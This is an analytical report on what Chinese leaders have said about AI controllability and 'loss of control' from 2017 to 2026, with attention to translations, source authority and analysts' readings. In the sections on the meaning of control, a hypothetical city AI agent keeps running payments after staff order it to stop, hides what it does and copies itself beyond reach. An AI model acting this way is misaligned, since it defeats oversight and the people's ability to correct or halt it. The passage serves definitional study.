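# Chinese leaders' statements on losing control of AI, and how Western analysts read them

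## Who speaks for China on AI, and what can "loss of control" mean?

Since 2017, senior Chinese officials have said that artificial intelligence (AI) must stay controllable. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, spoke publicly of the need to prevent "loss of control". AI safety researchers use that term for a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Analysts in the United States and Europe disagree about whether Xi and his colleagues mean the same thing. Some think Chinese leaders are sincerely worried that AI will escape human control, while others think they are worried about the Party's hold on power or are seeking a diplomatic advantage. What the leaders mean matters for the AI safety talks between Beijing and Washington, because two governments that fear different things will want different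 agreements.

Much of the disagreement arises because official Chinese statements differ greatly in weight and their key words have several meanings.

### Speakers and texts

According to Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst and scholar of Chinese elite politics, the authority of an official comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, printed her ranking in a footnote. Jason Li and a colleague later turned it into a chart for journalists in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017).

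By that rule Xi comes first. Below him is the Politburo, the group of about 25 senior Party leaders that he heads, and then the premier and vice-premiers, who run the cabinet (the State Council). A minister speaks for one portfolio. An ambassador presents the Foreign Ministry's position to the public in one foreign country and has more freedom over tone than over substance. Ministry spokespeople are fairly junior, but Miller and Swaine class their official statements as highly authoritative because the whole ministry stands behind them.

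Even Xi's words gain weight when the Party adopts them collectively. Holly Snape points out in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* that the general secretary delivers the report to the five-yearly Party Congress on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee. The Washington think tank CSIS calls that report arguably the most authoritative document in the Chinese system. The latest one dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so it predates the AI systems now under debate. The Party leadership and the State Council issue central directives, meaning laws, commands and guidelines. According to *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, these also carry the authority of the entire leadership.

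| Kind of text | Whose authority it carries | Main readers | What outsiders get to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party resolution, Congress report or central directive | The central leadership as a body | Officials who must carry it out | Usually the full text |
| Full speech by Xi | Xi himself | Cadres at home, or foreign guests and governments at an international event | The text as delivered, often with an official translation |
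| Summary of a Politburo study session | Xi, by way of the state news agency Xinhua | Officials first, foreigners second | Selected points from his closing remarks |
| Readout (a government's own summary of a meeting) | The government that issues it | Its own public and the other side | What that government chose to publish |
| Theory-journal essay | The author's post, or the editors if they sign it | Cadres and Party theorists | The full text |
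| Signed newspaper article | The author, unless the byline stands for an institution | The general public or specialists | The full text |

Most of the confusion comes from sources in the lower rows. After Donald Trump, then president-elect, spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* ran a headline about plans to take Taiwan by force and attributed it to Chinese state media. Its source was an editorial in *Global Times*, a mass-market paper under the *People's Daily*. The China Project quotes Miller as saying that nothing in *Global Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense. An editorial in the *People's Daily* itself carries more authority because that paper belongs to the Central Committee.

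Commentaries under pen names that pun on an institution fall between the two, and specialists disagree about how authoritative they are. The journalist Nectar Gan wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that articles signed "Ren Zhongping" are especially important in setting the official tone. Swaine at first treated the similar "Zhong Sheng" articles as quasi-authoritative, but in a later paper he called them at best a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source.

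Experts' papers can mislead in the same way. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati and Creemers compare four translated texts: a vice-minister's remarks, a cabinet readout, a white paper from a ministry's research institute, and a journal article by a professor and a master's student. The vice-minister and the cabinet focused mostly on productivity. The most anxious passages, which described ChatGPT as a way to sway public opinion and support American dominance, came from the professor and the student, who had the least authority of the four sources.

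The audience for a statement matters as much as the speaker's rank. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) reports that Beijing dismissed other countries' security worries about the Chinese equipment maker Huawei as "lame excuse[s]" when speaking abroad, while officials at home voiced much the same worries about foreign equipment in Chinese networks. A statement about AI risk made to foreign guests therefore counts for more when officials repeat it in documents that their own subordinates have to follow.

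Party writers also work in fixed phrases, and officials watch for small changes in them. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* describes a Chinese commentator who traces each slogan in such a report to earlier speeches and interprets small changes in wording. Because this language is so repetitive, a leader's first use of a new term is worth noticing, though it may only mean that a drafter has picked up a word already in fashion.

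### How a Politburo study session works

Before 2026, most of what outsiders knew of Xi's thinking on AI came from Politburo study sessions. Lance Gore describes their history and format in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020). Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, held the first session in December 2002, and the Politburo had completed 144 by October 2020. The members meet for about two hours in the Zhongnanhai leadership compound. An expert lectures for about 80 minutes, questions and discussion take 30, and the general secretary closes with ten minutes of remarks.

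Little of this is spontaneous. The Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the topics and the lecture content, and presumably vets the lecturers. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, needed four months and several mock seminars to prepare a 45-minute lecture. Xinhua then publishes what Gore calls a sanitised press release, which gives the topic, the lecturers and selected remarks by the general secretary but leaves out the discussion. The Party occasionally publishes the full remarks much later, as it did in August 2020 with Xi's speech at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics.

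The value of such a summary as evidence depends on what the sessions are for. Gore argues that under Xi they have turned from collective learning into "policy signalling or political charade". All 88 lecturers in Hu's first term were scholars, while Xi invited 35 non-scholars in his first term, many of them officials. Lecturers at earlier sessions believed that the sessions sometimes changed policy. One of them, Zhang Li of the Education Ministry, recalled that subsidies for poor rural students went up after a heated discussion of rural schooling in 2006.

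An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk takes a middle position, arguing that sessions mostly formalize and broadcast a view the leader already holds, but that action sometimes follows. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain, and a session on military governance in July 2023 came before a purge of generals.

The Politburo held sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. The summaries of these sessions are good evidence of what Xi wanted officials to hear, but outsiders can learn little from them about how strongly he felt it or what anyone else in the room thought. A public speech is easier to interpret because outsiders have the whole text and can see how much space each subject gets.

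### The words *shikong*, *kekong* and *anquan*

*Shikong* (失控) combines the characters for "lose" and "control". It is an everyday word that Chinese speakers use for a skidding car, an epidemic or a temper as readily as for a machine. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has been used in policy for longer, where it describes technology that the state can control.

*Anquan* (安全) is the hardest term to translate because it covers both "safety" and "security", and a Chinese author can use it without specifying which. In English, AI safety usually concerns harm from a system that malfunctions or pursues the wrong goal, while AI security concerns attackers, spies and enemies of the state.

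The stock official phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控) can be translated as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". The first suggests a system that does no accidental harm and obeys the people running it. The second suggests a system that hackers cannot enter and a foreign supplier cannot switch off. Only the context can show which meaning an official had in mind, and often it was both.

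Translators have handled *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", in different ways. In a note to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the translator explains that the word can mean either and that "security" fitted most of that text better. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper also uses "security" throughout, although its passage on "security issues" starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would consider a discussion of safety. The newsletter ChinAI uses both words, separated by a slash, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

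Official English versions do not settle such questions. In April 2025 Xi said AI could become an "international" public good, but Xinhua's English report translated this as "global". ChinaTalk's contributor considers this a significant mistranslation because "global" implies a benefit to the whole world at once, while "international" allows for deals with chosen partners.

### Four things that "control" may refer to

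Suppose a Chinese city runs its welfare payments through an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and that this agent also answers residents' questions. An official might say it was no longer controllable in any of these cases:

- It answers a question about Taiwan in terms that the Party forbids.
- A criminal gang breaks into it and redirects the payments.
- A foreign supplier cuts off the chips or software it runs on.
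- Staff order it to stop, and it goes on paying while hiding what it does.

The first case concerns political control. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a set of Chinese standards on AI *anquan* from that year puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of 31 main risks. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University likewise saw threats to "regime integrity" as a first priority of Chinese risk management, based on the texts he and Arcesati read.

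Chinese officials do not clearly separate the break-in, which is a matter of cybersecurity, from the cut-off, which is a matter of domestic supply. Brookings quotes Xi saying that cybersecurity is a condition of national security and that "core technologies" cannot be bought. It also reports his argument that China should adopt foreign technology only if it is "controllable". Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* (2024) traces the drive for self-reliance in "chokehold technologies" to Xi's wish to reduce the leverage of the United States and its allies.

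Only the last case is about humans directing the AI system itself, which is what the dispute over Xi's words concerns. Chinese writers do speak of control in this sense. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote of "runaway risks that could threaten human survival" and of keeping AI firmly under human control. China Daily quoted him on a new government framework for AI risk.

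One speech may contain several of these meanings. Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for technological self-reliance, for AI that is "safe and controllable", and for AI that stays under human control. Selective quotation could make him seem concerned only with trade or only with safety.

The term also has a looser official use. The framework that Hong was discussing, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Here the term means that dangerous information reaches the wrong people, even though the AI system may have done exactly what its user asked.

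### Loss of control as safety researchers define it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The welfare agent does not meet this definition if an engineer can shut it down within hours, but it does if it has copied itself onto machines that the city's staff cannot find, so that switching off the original would not stop it.

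Researchers distinguish between active and passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes this distinction from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the science. In the active form, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people gradually hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same. A Party theorist's concern for human judgment may be closer to the passive form than a Western reader expects.

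"Loss of control" has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared a range of definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether control can ever be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* suggests there is no clear way back. Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Their scale runs from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. Chinese officials who say *shikong* rarely indicate which degree they mean.

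Some Chinese experts do define the term, in words close to those their foreign colleagues use. In one report, CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes loss of control as an AI system's failure to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or people's inability to oversee it and intervene effectively. The report also lists loss of control over weapons knowledge, so even this specialist text uses the term both strictly and loosely.

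### Who counts as a Western analyst

"Western analyst" here means someone of any nationality who interprets Chinese policy from an institution in North America or Europe, mainly for governments, companies and readers there. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech includes a fair sample: Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, Samm Sacks of New America, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China and Xiaomeng Lu of the risk adviser Eurasia Group. Consultants have clients who need to know which rule comes next, while think-tank scholars are more likely to ask what the leadership believes.

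Much of the material comes from people in Asia. Gore works at the National University of Singapore, and *High Politics in China* (2026), from the Indian Takshashila Institution, reviews ten Politburo meetings and study sessions of 2025. Beijing also has its own organizations that address foreign audiences, including the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-described counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. A few months after the launch, ChinaTalk's contributor judged it to be mostly a talking shop for dealing with foreigners.

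The camps also overlap. China Media Project reports that two Chinese scientists who contributed to the 2025 standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The project's own researcher thinks Singer and Sheehan see too much convergence between Chinese and Western ideas of safety. Such collaborations give Western analysts better information than official texts alone would. They also mean that foreigners tend to hear most often from Chinese experts already engaged in the international debate on AI safety, who may not be typical of the officials who draft Xi's speeches.

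## What did Chinese leaders say about AI risk between 2017 and 2025?

In July 2017, the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a directive that officials at every level had to carry out. Most of it concerns growth. The State Council aims to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with core AI industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan (DigiChina's full English version, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’*, 2017).

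### The 2017 plan and the first study session

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan gave one paragraph of its opening analysis to AI's "uncertainties". It warned of problems with employment, law, personal privacy and international relations, and told officials to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Chinese leaders have repeated those three adjectives ever since, usually without explaining them.

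Under a later part of the plan, on supervision, officials were to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. They were also to build an "early warning mechanism" for monitoring AI security and prepare for emergencies in "complex AI scenarios". Xi returned to early warning and emergency preparation eight years later.

In a sentence about global governance, the State Council promised to study "robot alienation and safety supervision" as problems common to all countries. "Robot alienation" may refer to machines escaping human control, since Marxists use "alienation" for the process by which things people make come to rule over them. But the drafters did not explain the phrase, and they treated it as a topic for international study rather than a task for Chinese regulators.

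The drafters thought AI could threaten social order, but they also wanted to use it for social control. They looked forward to systems that would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help the state maintain social stability.

On 31 October 2018 Xi led the Politburo's first study session on AI. According to Xinhua's summary, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), he said AI has a "lead goose" effect, meaning it pulls the rest of the economy along. He urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier of research and wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He listed "autonomous operation" among AI's new characteristics but did not suggest it was a hazard.

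Xi raised risk near the end of his remarks, in a passage on public services that also recommended AI for smart cities and policing. He told officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". These comments on risk added little to the 2017 plan, except that they came from Xi himself.

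### 2023: data, a wild horse and human control

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Chinese leaders spoke about AI risk more often and to a wider range of audiences. On 30 May 2023, Xi chaired a Party meeting on national security. The Associated Press article *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) quotes Xinhua's report of the meeting on the need to "safeguard political security and improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". "Political security" is the Party's term for the safety of its own rule. The sentence also pairs AI with internet data, so it most naturally refers to information and power within China.

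The call in Xinhua's report to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios" refers to national security as a whole, though a reader could take it to be about AI. Also on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement on "the risk of extinction from AI", signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, among others. The shared date could mislead readers, because nothing that Associated Press quoted from the Party meeting refers to extinction or to machines outwitting people. The agency also quoted a Beijing newspaper's account of the Party's position, which repeated Xi's 2018 sentence on risk almost word for word.

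Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, went further seven weeks later, at a Security Council meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. He spoke in Chinese, and there are two English versions of his best-known lines. In the UN's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), he wants to prevent AI "from running away from us like a wild horse" and to ensure that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments". The Chinese mission's own English text, reproduced in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, uses the phrases "runaway wild horse" and "stop button". Stopping a system may be more permanent than pausing it, but the difference in wording comes from the translators and is too slight to support an argument.

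In both versions, Zhang asked governments to prevent "autonomous machine killing" and ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He added that AI's effects might exceed human understanding. In 2017 and 2018 the leadership had only asked for AI to be controllable, whereas Zhang described the failure he wanted to avoid and proposed a remedy, keeping humans able to switch AI off. He also told leading technology companies to avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious consequences.

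In the same speech, Zhang also said that misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists would pose "a significant threat to international peace and security". He accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" and of forming exclusive clubs to hold others back, a complaint aimed mainly at Washington. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, quotes his remarks about the horse and the button in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) but leaves out the accusation about hegemony. Readers who know the speech only from such compilations will think it was more narrowly focused than it was.

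Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who briefed the Council that day, gave a stronger warning than Ambassador Zhang. According to MIRI, Zeng said that AI might cause human extinction. He spoke as an expert, and Zhang did not repeat the claim.

Three months later, Xi himself endorsed the idea of human control. On 18 October 2023 he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of China's partner countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry posted the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. Under its fifth proposal, research and development organizations should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and make their systems easier to explain, predict, review and trace. This proposal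 concerns the AI system itself and the people who build it. A government expert committee had already made the same request within China in its 2021 AI ethics guidelines.

One clause in the Initiative's eleven proposals concerns human control. The other proposals cover national sovereignty, privacy, discrimination, terrorist misuse and equal rights for developing countries. In one, the ministry objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, by which it presumably meant American controls on chip exports. A foreign government that accepted the Initiative as a statement on safety would also have to accept these positions.

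### 2024: a red line at Davos and a line in a resolution

Apart from Xi, Premier Li Qiang was the most senior official to speak about human control of AI before 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024, he said that people must control machines and must not let machines control them (Caixin Global, *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development*, 2024). He also wanted a red line in AI development that nobody would cross, but did not say where it lay.

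Li said this in a long reply to a question after his speech, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. A premier's answers at Davos are rarely improvised, but fewer people review them than review a Party resolution. The rest of the reply was conventional. In the extract published by the World Economic Forum (2024), Li called AI a "double-edged sword" that "poses risks to security and ethics", much as Zhang had in New York.

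In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party included AI safety in a Central Committee resolution on reform, one of its most authoritative kinds of document. The Committee adopted the resolution on 18 July at its Third Plenum, a meeting that has traditionally dealt with the economy, and published it three days later, according to Xinhua's *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). The resolution is 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*.

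One of those measures concerns AI *anquan*, which English versions translate as either "security" or "safety". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) says China "will set up AI security supervision system". In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI translate the same passage as a need to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety".

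*The Economist*, as quoted by MIRI, reported that the resolution listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and that the Party was calling for the monitoring of AI safety for the first time. A second AI measure in the resolution covers the development and management of generative AI, which produces text and images. Bloomberg's list places it directly after the reform of internet management, which in China includes censorship. So the Central Committee seems to have treated AI both as a public hazard and as a problem of what people read online. It gave few details of either measure, and China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) notes that commentators complained of the same vagueness throughout the resolution.

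In November 2024 Xi also agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

### January 2025: Ding Xuexiang's metaphors

The most quoted images in Chinese leaders' statements on AI risk come from Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, who used them at Davos on 21 January 2025. None of them appears in his prepared address, published as *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025). There he mentioned AI alongside quantum technology and biomedicine as an opportunity to seize, and regretted that poorer countries were falling behind in AI.

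Ding Xuexiang compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver would not dare to press the accelerator without knowing that the brake worked. He was answering a question from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum (official account: Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation*, 2025). He said that "disorderly competition" between countries would turn AI governance into a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He hoped that rules made through the United Nations would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a "Pandora's box".

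Ding used the rhino to describe a race between governments with nobody in charge of the rules, not a rogue machine. He said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", and he offered the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model. His brake metaphor is closer to the question of human control, though he used it to explain China's general approach of balancing development with *anquan*. He then said that China already had robust regulatory systems and was confident of managing AI well.

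Accounts of Ding's remarks also differ in wording. The interpreter at Davos, whom MIRI quotes, said "reckless competition", which is stronger than the official "disorderly". In the *China Daily* article *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, Cao (2025) wrote of a Pandora's box "of uncontrollable risks", but the official account has no such phrase. The phrase is probably the reporter's, so the article is not good evidence that Ding warned of uncontrollable AI.

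### What changed between the 2018 and 2025 study sessions

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xinhua again published a summary, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The two summaries have the same author, format and audience, so comparing them is fairer than comparing, say, a Party resolution with an answer at Davos.

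| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the session | The current status and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| How Xi described the risks | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Measures against them | Analysis and prevention; research on legal, ethical and social issues; better laws and ethical principles | Faster work on laws, application specifications and ethical criteria; systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
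| What officials should protect | The people's interests and national security | Not specified |
| Closing formula | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" |
| Position in the text | Two sentences in a paragraph on public services | A paragraph of its own |

The formula is the same in Chinese, and translators introduced the difference between "secure" and "safety". The adjective, the list of systems and the separate paragraph did change.

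Wagner and Zhou wrote in DigiChina's forum that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". But the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published that July, had already referred to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". Xi also balanced the risks with an "unprecedented opportunity for development", which he mentioned first in the same sentence.

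The three systems also had precedents. The 2017 plan included early warning and emergency preparation, and Zhang had asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms". Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics guidelines and in the February 2025 revision of China's national emergency plan. Xi put monitoring, warning and response together and gave them to the Politburo as a task. Such a system could apply to a power grid failure, the mass spread of faked videos or an AI system that did not shut down when ordered to, but Xi did not name any risk scenario or type of AI.

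The separate paragraph on risk is a smaller change than it looks. By a rough count of the English translations, Xi's remarks on risk run to about 75 words in each year. Xinhua cut the material around them, so his remarks as a whole shrank from around 1,000 words to just under 600, and the share given to risk rose from about 7 percent to about 13 percent. Different translators worked on the two texts, so small differences in length mean nothing, but the risk passage clearly did not grow.

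Nearly everything else in both texts is about development. Xi's 2018 remarks fill four paragraphs, on AI's strategic value, research, the economy, and public services, and risk is a small part of the last. His 2025 remarks fill six. The first four cover China's overall position, research and chips, data and industry, and funding and education. The fifth covers risk. The sixth, on international cooperation, has no counterpart in 2018, as ChinaTalk's contributor pointed out. Xi uses it to offer help to poorer countries and call for global rules and standards "at an early date".

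Xi also used *kekong* ("controllable") in two senses in 2025. In the paragraph on risk, he wanted AI to be controllable. Three paragraphs earlier, he had asked for chips and software that were "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), which the editor of DigiChina's forum explains as free from troublesome dependence on foreigners. A search of the Chinese text for *kekong* would find both uses, but the earlier one is about supply.

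Gao Wen of Peking University, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who did so in 2025, both took the dangers of AI seriously. ChinaTalk reports that Gao later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area. Zheng, a computer vision specialist, has called AI a double-edged sword and recalled that past technologies caused disasters. Xinhua published neither lecture, so it is unknown whether either man discussed these dangers with the Politburo.

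### July 2025: Li Qiang in Shanghai

Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), which China holds each year in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. According to the official summary, translated by Geopolitechs (2025), he said that however technology evolves, it should be "harnessed and controlled by humanity". He had made the same point at Davos, but this time he made it in a scripted speech at an event his own government hosted. He also said that AI's risks had "drawn widespread attention" and that countries urgently needed a consensus on balancing development and safety.

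Li's three proposals instead covered wider access to AI, joint innovation and shared governance. The main news was his plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. He also quoted Xi, who had said in Shanghai that April that AI was close to explosive growth and needed stronger policy support.

The conference also released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Its preamble echoes Xi's sentence from April, citing "unprecedented opportunities" and "unparalleled risks and challenges". The tenth point, on safety, proposes risk testing, sharing information about threats, emergency response and research to make AI easier to interpret, all to prevent "misuse and abuse". The plan includes controllability among its principles, but none of the thirteen points contains Li's line about human control.

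### Which statements are about AI escaping human direction?

Four of the statements are at least partly about losing control of AI: Zhang's speech of July 2023, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and Li Qiang's remarks in January 2024 and July 2025. Zhang came closest to what safety researchers mean by loss of control, since he spoke of risks beyond human control and of people's ability to halt a system. The Initiative and Li's remarks state the principle that humans should stay in charge, without describing how they might lose control.

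Chinese leaders also raised AI risks other than loss of control. The May 2023 security meeting dealt with political security and data. Most of the 2017 plan deals with jobs, privacy and ethics, and large parts of Zhang's speech and the Initiative deal with terrorists, discrimination and foreign interference. Ding's answer at Davos was mainly about rivalry between states.

The 2018 and 2025 study sessions and the Third Plenum resolution fit neither group, because they called for controllable or safe AI without saying what might go wrong. The term "robot alienation" in the 2017 plan is just as unclear.

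Leaders made all four clear statements to foreign or mixed audiences: the Security Council, the Belt and Road Forum, Davos and an international conference in Shanghai. Their statements to Chinese officials were vague. The reason may be that diplomats had learned which words foreigners wanted to hear, or it may equally be that the Party's internal language changes slowly and *kekong* already seemed sufficient. Through July 2025, Xi's published remarks to the Politburo had not gone beyond that word.

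## What has Xi Jinping said about loss of control in 2026?

In January 2026, Xi told the Politburo that China should prepare for *shikong* ("loss of control") of technology. Until then he had used only the milder term *kekong* ("controllable"). Outsiders did not learn of the January remark until June. In July he used *shikong* again, this time in public and about AI. At two summits with Donald Trump in the autumn, he spoke of "human control".

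### January: a phrase missing from Xinhua's summary

On 30 January, the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", six fields the Party leadership had picked as new sources of growth: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks, and embodied AI, which acts through robots and other machines. Xinhua published its summary the next day. In CSIS's translation, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks" but does not name any.

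The full speech came out on 1 June in *Qiushi*, a leading journal of the Central Committee, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had announced the day before. In the full text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026) ("Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries"), Xi lists three "new types of risk": technology out of control (技术失控, *jishu shikong*), breaches of ethics and the abuse of data. He wants officials to anticipate these risks by building systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xinhua had left out both the risks and the systems.

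This statement was meant mainly for a domestic audience, unlike the clearest earlier ones about human control. Xi gave the speech to the Politburo, and most readers of *Qiushi* are Party officials. Xinhua's summary, which foreign analysts read closely, left out the phrase. Xinhua would have had good reason to include it if Xi had chosen it to impress foreigners.

That argument has limits. Party editors can revise a speech before they print it, so the phrase may date from the spring. The phrase also applies to all six industries, and in biomanufacturing "out of control" could mean an escaped microbe. Xi raised these risks in one sentence of his fifth and last point, after planning, research, companies and funding. In the same sentence he asked for regulation that would leave industry room to grow.

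### 8 July: the double-edged sword

On 8 July Xi addressed about 4,300 people in Beijing's Great Hall of the People. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), the meeting combined the national science awards, the assemblies of China's academies of sciences and engineering, and the congress of its national association for science and technology.

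Xi set the scientists six tasks, the last of which was to strengthen the ethics and security of science and technology. In the full Chinese text, printed by Hubei Daily (2026), he says the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies is increasingly apparent. He asks for clear ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and for better risk assessment, monitoring, warning and emergency response. He does not use the word *shikong*.

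The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that his tone on AI had shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". This reading has some support, since Xi spoke of "potential" risks in 2018 and of an effect people could already see in 2026. But he called that effect a double-edged sword, which implies benefits as well as risks, and Premier Li Qiang had applied the same cliché to AI in 2024.

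The rest of the speech was about winning a technological race. Ethics and security took up two of its 24 paragraphs, and Xi put AI first among the frontier fields in which he wanted major national projects. Even in those two paragraphs, he told his audience to promote Chinese proposals abroad and increase China's say over international rules. Nine days later, he presented such proposals himself in Shanghai.

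### 17 July: the loss-of-control sentence in two languages

Xi attended the World AI Conference (WAIC) in person for the first time and spoke at the opening, as did the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four proposals, described China's record and announced aid for developing countries. He mentioned loss of control in the second-to-last paragraph.

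In Chinese the passage is a single sentence of four clauses. The official English version divides it in two.

| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能技术发展越是一日千里 | The faster AI technology races ahead, | "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" |
| 向上向善、造福人类的方向越要正确锚定 | the more surely we must fix its course towards good and the benefit of humanity, | "we must ensure its development is for the positive, for good and for humanity" |
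| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | the more exactly we must judge how far regulation and governance should go, | "We must make its oversight and governance precise and effective" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | and the more promptly we must improve measures to guard against loss of control. | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

The official English translation's main omission is the Chinese pattern *yue ... yue* (越……越), "the more ... the more". Xi says that the faster AI develops, the more safeguards are needed, so a government that sees AI accelerating should hurry to improve them. In the translation, AI's speed is only background to a list of duties. The translators also replaced "promptly" (及时) with "constantly", which suggests steady upkeep rather than a deadline.

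The third clause is more cautious in Chinese than in English. *Chidu* (尺度) is a yardstick or a proper limit, and a regulator who judges it exactly is neither too strict nor too lax. An official who feared overregulation could quote that clause with approval. The word for "improve" (完善) also implies that measures against loss of control already exist, so Xi was not announcing a new programme.

Neither version specifies who might lose control of what. The sentence is about AI technology, and earlier in the speech Xi asks that AI stay "always under human control", so the natural reading is that people might lose control of AI. But he does not mention an AI system that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists being switched off, so his words fit both the strict meaning that safety researchers give "loss of control" and looser ones.

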